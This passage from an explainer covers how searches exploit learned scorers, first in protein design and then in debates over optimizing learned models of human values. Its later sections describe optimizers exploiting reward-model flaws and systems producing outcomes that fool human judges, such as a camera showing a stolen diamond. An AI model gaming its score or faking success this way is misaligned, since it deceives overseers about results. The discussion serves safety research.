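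A second network, ProteinMPNN, helped make the designs usable. Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN*. It solves the reverse of AlphaFold2's problem by proposing a sequence that should fold into a given *backbone*, the path of the chain in space without the side groups that distinguish the amino acids. On natural backbones, it chose the natural amino acid 52.4% of the time, compared with 32.9% for Rosetta, a physics-based program.

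Wicky and colleagues kept the backbones that AlphaFold2 had predicted but discarded the sequences. ProteinMPNN wrote 24 to 48 new sequences for each backbone, and AlphaFold2 checked that they still folded as intended. The laboratory results were very different:

| Result | Original sequences | Rewritten sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Designs tested | 150 | 96 |
| Median yield per litre | 9 mg | 247 mg |
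| High yield | Almost none | 71 |
| Size consistent with the design | No confirmed successes | 50 |
| Number of chains confirmed by a stricter test | – | At least 21 |

Dauparas and colleagues count 73 soluble designs in the same experiment, not 71. Wicky and colleagues also determined the crystal structures of seven designs. These structures differed from the predicted shapes by a median of 0.6 ångströms, less than the length of a typical chemical bond.

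The two groups of designs were not perfectly matched, because the rewritten ones used only some of the backbones and had to pass a slightly stricter confidence threshold. But this mismatch is unlikely to explain a 27-fold difference in yield. Many of the shapes the search found were evidently realistic, and the exploit was mainly in the sequences.

Testing the sequences with a second structure predictor could have provided a warning before anyone made the proteins. Wicky and colleagues ran them through RF2, an updated version of the RoseTTAFold network. RF2 did not confidently predict the intended shape for most of the original sequences, but it did for almost all of the rewritten ones.

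### What a second model adds to a penalty

Bayes's rule helps explain why rewriting works. For a sequence x and a shape S,

P(x|S) ∝ P(S|x)·P(x)

AlphaFold2's confidence acts roughly like P(S|x), the probability that sequence x has shape S. Hallucination ignores P(x), the probability of x among real proteins, so it can produce a bizarre sequence if the confidence is high enough. ProteinMPNN was trained on real proteins to estimate P(x|S) directly, which takes both factors into account. In the terms used earlier, P(x|S) is a tilted distribution with P(x) as the prior, log P(S|x) as the score and an optimization pressure of 1.

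Penalizing unusual sequences could also add P(x) to the search. But the search would then maximize AlphaFold2's score minus the penalty, so it could still select a sequence whose score was too high by more than the penalty. ProteinMPNN takes only the backbone as input, so a flaw that depends on a particular combination of amino acids can't pass directly into the new sequence.

Dauparas and colleagues suggest that the exact coordinates of a crystal structure may still contain traces of the original amino acids. Shifting the atoms randomly by about 0.02 ångströms during training made ProteinMPNN worse at recovering sequences from crystal structures but better at recovering them from structures predicted by AlphaFold2. Rewriting the sequence also can't repair an impossible backbone.

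A second predictor can reject a design without changing it. Suppose a search returns 100 designs, of which 20 work and 80 are exploits. If the second predictor accepts 90% of the working designs and 5% of the exploits, 22 designs remain and 18 of them work, or 82%. If the two predictors share many flaws and the second accepts half of the exploits instead, 58 designs remain and only 31% of them work. Shared flaws limit comparisons between reward models in the same way.

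*Design of linear and cyclic peptide binders from protein sequence information* (2025) uses such a check on designs for short protein chains. It argues that two predictors trained independently on different data are unlikely to agree on a wrong structure. This argument is more convincing if the search has not used the second predictor, because a search that used both could look for sequences that fool both. Even reusing the first predictor to filter designs is less risky than optimizing against it for a long time. Wicky and colleagues note that they checked only dozens of rewritten sequences per backbone, while the original search had evaluated hundreds.

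### BindCraft

BindCraft, published in 2025, combines these ideas to design *binders*, proteins that attach to a chosen target protein. According to *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* (2026) and *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* (2026), it works as follows:

1. The user chooses a target protein and a range of lengths for the binder, and BindCraft starts from a random sequence.
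2. AlphaFold2-Multimer, a version trained on groups of proteins, predicts how the binder and target fit together.
3. Backpropagation through this network shows how to change the sequence to improve the score. By default, BindCraft uses five versions of the network, to avoid relying on the biases of one.
4. SolubleMPNN, a relative of ProteinMPNN, rewrites the parts of the binder that do not touch the target.
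5. The single-protein version of AlphaFold2 checks the result, and PyRosetta, a physics-based program, supplies further measurements for filtering.

Step 3 resembles activation maximization, but it optimizes a sequence instead of an image. Step 4 leaves the contact surface from the search unchanged, presumably because rewriting it could destroy the binding, so only the filters or laboratory tests can catch an exploit at that surface.

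*Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* and *Structural T‐Cell Receptor Analysis in the Age of Machine Learning* (2026) both report that between 10% and 100% of the designs bound in laboratory tests, depending on the target. Even 10% is useful, because a laboratory can test dozens of designs. But the rate applies to designs that passed the filters, so it measures the whole procedure, and we can't infer from it how many exploits the search produced.

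*Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides* (2025) tested BindCraft, without adjusting it, on peptides, which are shorter than the small proteins it was built to design. BindCraft produced strong binders for the cancer-related protein MDM2 and for one site on another protein, WDR5. None of its designs for the PD-1/PD-L1 interface, a target of cancer drugs, bound detectably, even though they had high scores and had passed several filters.

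Laboratory tests are also needed to compare design methods fairly. *Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design* (2026) notes that optimizing through a predictor has so far outperformed generators trained to produce binders directly. Part of this advantage may come from using the same predictor to guide the search and filter the results. BindCraft filters with a different version of AlphaFold2 from the one it optimizes against, but the two are closely related. Making equal numbers of designs from each method and measuring how many bind would remove that part of the advantage.

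## The dispute over optimizing a learned model of human values

A laboratory can measure whether a protein binds to its target, but a network's estimate of how good an outcome would be for people would be harder to check. An advanced AI system might choose what to do by searching for plans whose predicted outcomes score highly on such an estimate. It would then be optimizing plans against a model, as is done with pictures, and a plan that exploited an error in the estimate could do great harm.

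This worry is older than modern neural networks. Bill Hibbard proposed training machines to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and then making human happiness their goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that a powerful machine with such a goal might fill the universe with tiny smiling faces. Hibbard replied in 2006 that such an advanced machine would recognize expressions better than people do, so tiny pictures of smiles would not fool it. Yudkowsky also argued that human values are fragile, meaning that an AI system whose goals lacked just one of them could produce a worthless future. For example, a machine that valued good experiences but had nothing like boredom might work out the single best experience and repeat it forever.

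### Faces with noses

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists gaps in the argument that superhuman AI threatens human existence. One gap concerns the claim that human values are fragile. Faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face, yet networks trained on photographs of people draw faces with noses and with many details that a programmer writing rules for a face might forget. Grace suggests that networks may learn human values from examples just as well, leaving only small errors. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* summarizes a similar argument by Garfinkel, who asks why systems that can recognize faces and fly helicopters should be unable to understand human preferences.

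Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, replied in a tweet: "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He accepted that AI can work out what a face is, but argued that the image a model rates as most face-like may not look much like a face.

Others replied that Grace had missed the older concern. They said everyone expected a very capable AI system to understand human values eventually, and that the hard part was always getting it to adopt those values as its goals. The record only partly supports this. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the real problem was communicating a category like "good", which no set of training examples could fully specify. If examples turn out to work better than he expected, that helps anyone who wants to train a goal into a system before it is powerful. But a network that contains an accurate model of human values doesn't necessarily act on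 it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), responding to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument for its critics to answer, and the history of this point supports their complaint.

### What "most face-like" means

On one reading of Soares's challenge, the most face-like image is the one that is most probable under a face generator. StyleGAN2-ADA, for instance, turns a list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution into a face. The most probable list is all zeros, and the face it produces looks normal. But the most probable output may not be good. A language model's most probable essay may be a single word, so someone who wants an excellent essay needs a way to judge quality.

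Soares more likely meant the image that scores highest on a face detector. What that image looks like depends on the detector and the search method. Plain gradient ascent on an ordinary classifier gives speckle, while robust classifiers and searches at many resolutions have produced recognizable pictures. Bladon and Bent's optimized image for the brain's face area only partly meets the challenge, because it looks only roughly like a face.

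Human vision might fail the same test. An image that maximized the response of a person's face-detecting cells would probably look strange too, and many of the images that Ponce and colleagues evolved to excite monkey neurons showed nothing identifiable. Brains with such cells still recognize faces very well. A strange maximum is therefore poor evidence that a system lacks the concept of a face, though it is much better evidence that nobody should use the system's score as a target for unlimited search.

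### The case for sampling

Defenders of the face analogy say that Soares's challenge describes a method that modern image generators don't use. A guided diffusion model samples from a prior reweighted by the score instead of searching for the highest-scoring image, so extra computing power doesn't push it towards an extreme. More sampling steps bring its output closer to the intended distribution, a larger generator makes the pictures more realistic, and a better *discriminator* (the part that judges whether a picture fits the prompt) makes them fit the prompt more closely. Bizarre pictures appear when someone sets the discriminator's weight too high, which defenders see as breaking a good system.

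A planning system could work the same way. Its prior would be a generative model of how events might unfold, and its discriminator would estimate how good each course of events is. The system would sample a plan that is both realistic and good. An unrealistic plan, the equivalent of a garbled face, would fail. The dangerous failure would be a realistic but bad plan, like a highly realistic picture of a corpse when the request was for a happy child. To prevent that, developers would need a discriminator that keeps up with the generator. Defenders are encouraged that networks could recognize images with superhuman accuracy well before they could generate realistic ones, since judging plans may likewise be easier than making them.

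Protein design offers some support, because sequences sampled from ProteinMPNN worked far better in the laboratory than those found by searching for high AlphaFold2 confidence. The protein shapes still came from that search, so sampling corrected the search's output but did not replace the search.

The defenders are right that sampling more accurately is different from maximizing. However, a prior over realistic outcomes protects only against unrealistic exploits. Training on reward models led to garish colours and too many lists, both of which also occur in ordinary pictures and text. Similarly, a plan that scores well on a flawed discriminator could be realistic at every step.

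Users can also bring back the search by choosing among samples. Suppose one plan in a million has a flaw that gives it the highest score. A single draw will almost certainly avoid it. If someone draws 10 plans and keeps the best, the chance of getting the flawed one is about one in 100,000. With a million draws, the chance rises to 63%, even though the generator and discriminator haven't changed.

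### Accuracy on typical cases

Critics of the analogy say it compares two different kinds of function. A face generator has to reproduce a distribution, so only its typical outputs need to be right. A value function scores outcomes so that a search can choose the ones with high scores. It therefore has to be right about whatever outcomes the search finds, which is much harder than being right about typical ones.

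*Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) describes an experiment in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million new ones. But the boundary it learned was an ellipsoid, and most of the ellipsoid's axes were too short or too long. Some ended inside the inner sphere and others outside the outer one, so the network would still misclassify some points on both spheres.

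A made-up case with 500 dimensions shows how this can happen. Suppose the network squares each coordinate of a point, multiplies half of the squares by 1.2 and the rest by 0.4, and adds them up. It classifies the point as inner if the total is below 1. Random points on the inner sphere have totals close to 0.8, and random points on the outer sphere have totals close to 1.35. The totals vary so little with this many coordinates that the chance of an error on a random point is below one in a quadrillion. But a search for the inner point with the highest total will put the point's whole length into one coordinate whose square is multiplied by 1.2. This raises the total to 1.2, so the network classifies the point as outer. A search for the outer point with the lowest total reaches 0.68, which the network classifies as inner. All 500 axes of the network's decision boundary have the wrong length,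 and no feasible test on random points would reveal it.

How much such errors matter depends on the harm they do. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes low-stakes from high-stakes learning. If an image generator draws a bad face, its developers lose almost nothing and can use the mistake as a training example. If a single mistake could be catastrophic, developers may not get the chance to learn from it. Even a system that errs once in a million decisions will make about a thousand mistakes in a billion.

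Some people who like Grace's argument reply that one mistake in a million would still be wonderful news if the alternative is a system that nearly always aims at something worthless. That is a fair answer to the most pessimistic forecasts. But an error rate measured on ordinary cases is a poor guide to how often a system that searches will land on a mistake, as the spheres example shows.

### Whether training can remove the flaws

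In 2018, Yudkowsky expected networks trained by gradient descent to keep "weird squiggles", special inputs on which they break, even with more computing power. He doubted that, by the time people were building human-level AI, anyone would have a competitive method free of squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find. Christiano thought it more likely that classifying every slightly altered image correctly just takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them. With enough of both, he thought adversarial training would probably work.

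*Ironing Out the Squiggles* leans towards Christiano, mainly because of an experiment by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo. They trained image classifiers to resist changes with an L2 size of up to 10, then searched for changes of up to 30 that altered the classifiers' answers. Two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. The changes they found also altered the answers of people who saw the images for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size did not.

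This is real progress on images, and it holds for changes up to three times as large as those used in training. But an unlimited search can make changes well beyond those that a robust classifier withstands.

Adversarial training is harder to extend to values. A reply to *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that the method needs a description of what the attacker may do and correct labels for the attacked inputs. For images, researchers assume that a slightly altered picture keeps its label. No obvious measure of distance between possible futures guarantees that a small change keeps the label, and a system that plans on a large scale would not stay within a small distance anyway. Asking people to label each new case would be slow, and it could fail because people may have squiggles too, as the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues suggests.

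### Two predictions

The exchange also produced testable predictions, including one about *generative adversarial networks* (GANs), which train an image generator together with a discriminator that learns to tell the generator's images from photographs. Critics predicted that if the discriminator stopped learning while the generator continued, the generator would find a defect in the discriminator and start producing images that are obviously wrong to people.

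In the closest image-generation experiments, researchers trained generators against frozen reward models. The prediction came true in a milder form, as the pictures developed visible faults but remained recognizable. The generators started out good and training changed them only to a limited extent, so the experiments don't show where unlimited training would end. A reward model also differs from a GAN's discriminator, which has learned only to catch one generator's mistakes.

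Defenders ask why anyone would freeze the discriminator instead of continuing to train it alongside the generator. One answer is that training it requires new labels, so when people stop rating a system's behaviour, the network that predicts their ratings is frozen, even if nobody intended this. Retraining helps while it continues, but in Bukharin and colleagues' experiments with text, it mainly delayed the decline.

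The other prediction, made by a critic, was that getting good faces out of a diffusion model with classifier guidance would be very fiddly or impossible if the model had been trained on every kind of image except those containing faces. Nobody in the exchange reported trying this, but the formula for the tilted distribution suggests why it should be hard. If the prior gives faces a probability of exactly zero, multiplying by exp(βs) leaves it at zero however high faces score. A real network would give faces some tiny probability, but statues, dolls or animals' heads might score nearly as well and be far more probable under the prior.

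Even so, "impossible" seems too strong, since robust classifiers and CLIP have produced recognizable pictures without a separate image generator. Those pictures are also evidence against the other side's claim that a discriminator cannot contain enough information to generate good images. A good enough score could supply much of what the prior lacks. But to get a face, the user would have to weight the score heavily enough to override the prior, which would then protect less against the score's errors.

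### Outcomes that people misjudge

The argument so far assumes that someone can supply correct labels. This is nearly true for faces, because a picture that looks like a face to everyone is a picture of a face, and a generator cannot do better by deceiving the people who judge it. But an outcome can look good without being good. A camera in a vault can show a diamond after a thief has taken it, and a staged display can hide a disaster. If a task is very difficult, people need to ensure that faking success is at least as hard as achieving it.

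A network trained on human judgements of outcomes might learn to predict what people would say about an outcome rather than whether it is good. It would match the labels perfectly, including the mistaken ones. This could even be easier to learn, because predicting one person's reaction may be simpler than predicting the world. Judging a plan adds another source of error, since the judge has to predict where the plan leads before deciding whether that is good.

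One proposed safeguard is to give a high score only to outcomes that people confidently call good, and a low score to any they are unsure or disagree about. This would deal with many strange cases. For example, a world that differed from ours only by a small change in the geometry of space and time would get a low score, because the change would alter all of chemistry in ways that nobody could easily foresee. But the search could still find outcomes that people confidently but wrongly call good, and the safeguard would give those a high score.

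This objection changes what the face analogy can prove. Some people convinced by Grace's argument accepted the objection and concluded that the complexity of human values was no longer the main obstacle. They thought the harder problem was *eliciting latent knowledge*, getting a model to report what it has worked out about the world when that differs from what a person would believe.

### Limiting the search and the cost of typicality

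If neither the network nor the people who label its data can be right about everything, designers can instead limit how hard a system optimizes. A *quantilizer*, for example, ranks possible actions by score, takes the top fraction q of the prior's probability, and draws an action at random from that part. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the prior, so if harmful actions have a total prior probability of δ, the quantilizer chooses one with probability at most δ/q.

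In the earlier example of a hidden flaw, tilting the prior with β = 1.1 put 12% of samples in the flaw and gave an average true worth of 1.9. A quantilizer that draws from the top 1% lands in the flaw about once in nine trillion draws, and its samples have an average true worth of about 2.7. The flaw's enormous score makes no difference, because a quantilizer uses scores only to rank samples. The bound depends only on the prior, so it also holds when the score reproduces a human mistake.

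The bound on harmful actions also applies to good ones. If an excellent plan has a probability of one in a trillion under the prior, a quantilizer with q = 1% chooses it at most once in 10 billion draws. To choose it half the time, q would have to be about two in a trillion, and the quantilizer could then choose an equally rare disaster just as often if its score were high enough. The guarantee also weakens over repeated decisions. If harmful actions have a probability of one in a billion and q is one in a thousand, the risk is up to one in a million for each decision and up to about 1% over 10,000 decisions.

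Critics think this drawback rules out typicality as a general solution. They expect most good futures to look strange to people today, and they think a system that stays close to what people have done before could not bring them about. Researchers saw a small version of this problem when a strong KL penalty made an image generator much worse at drawing larger numbers of objects than it had drawn in training.

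Defenders answer that the prior need not come from human behaviour. A planner could learn it from simulated futures, including the results of its own earlier plans, and could then propose things that no person would think of. But this would give up much of the safety of a prior based on human actions, which are usually survivable because people have been taking them for a long time. Simulated futures have no such record, so a prior learned from them would mainly guarantee that a plan is realistic. Even a prior based on human actions would not rule out every dangerous plan, because a person might try to build a powerful maximizer.

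Competition may also discourage restraint. One critic argues that current diffusion planners are far worse at finding rare, very high-value plans than tree search, the method game-playing programs use to examine many sequences of moves. Tree search is also good at finding errors in the world model it relies on. Defenders doubt that tree search will scale to general planning, but developers will have a reason to use it or something like it if it gives better results on ordinary tasks.

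Another proposal in the exchange replaces the learned values with a simpler target, *empowerment*, which is roughly people's ability to bring about whatever they may want later. Its advocate argues that nearly every goal is easier to reach with more options, so increasing people's options should serve their values without anyone having to specify them. The advocate considers empowerment the target least open to exploitation, but concedes that any practical system would have to approximate it, and that a strong search might exploit the approximation. The approximation would need the same tests as any other score.
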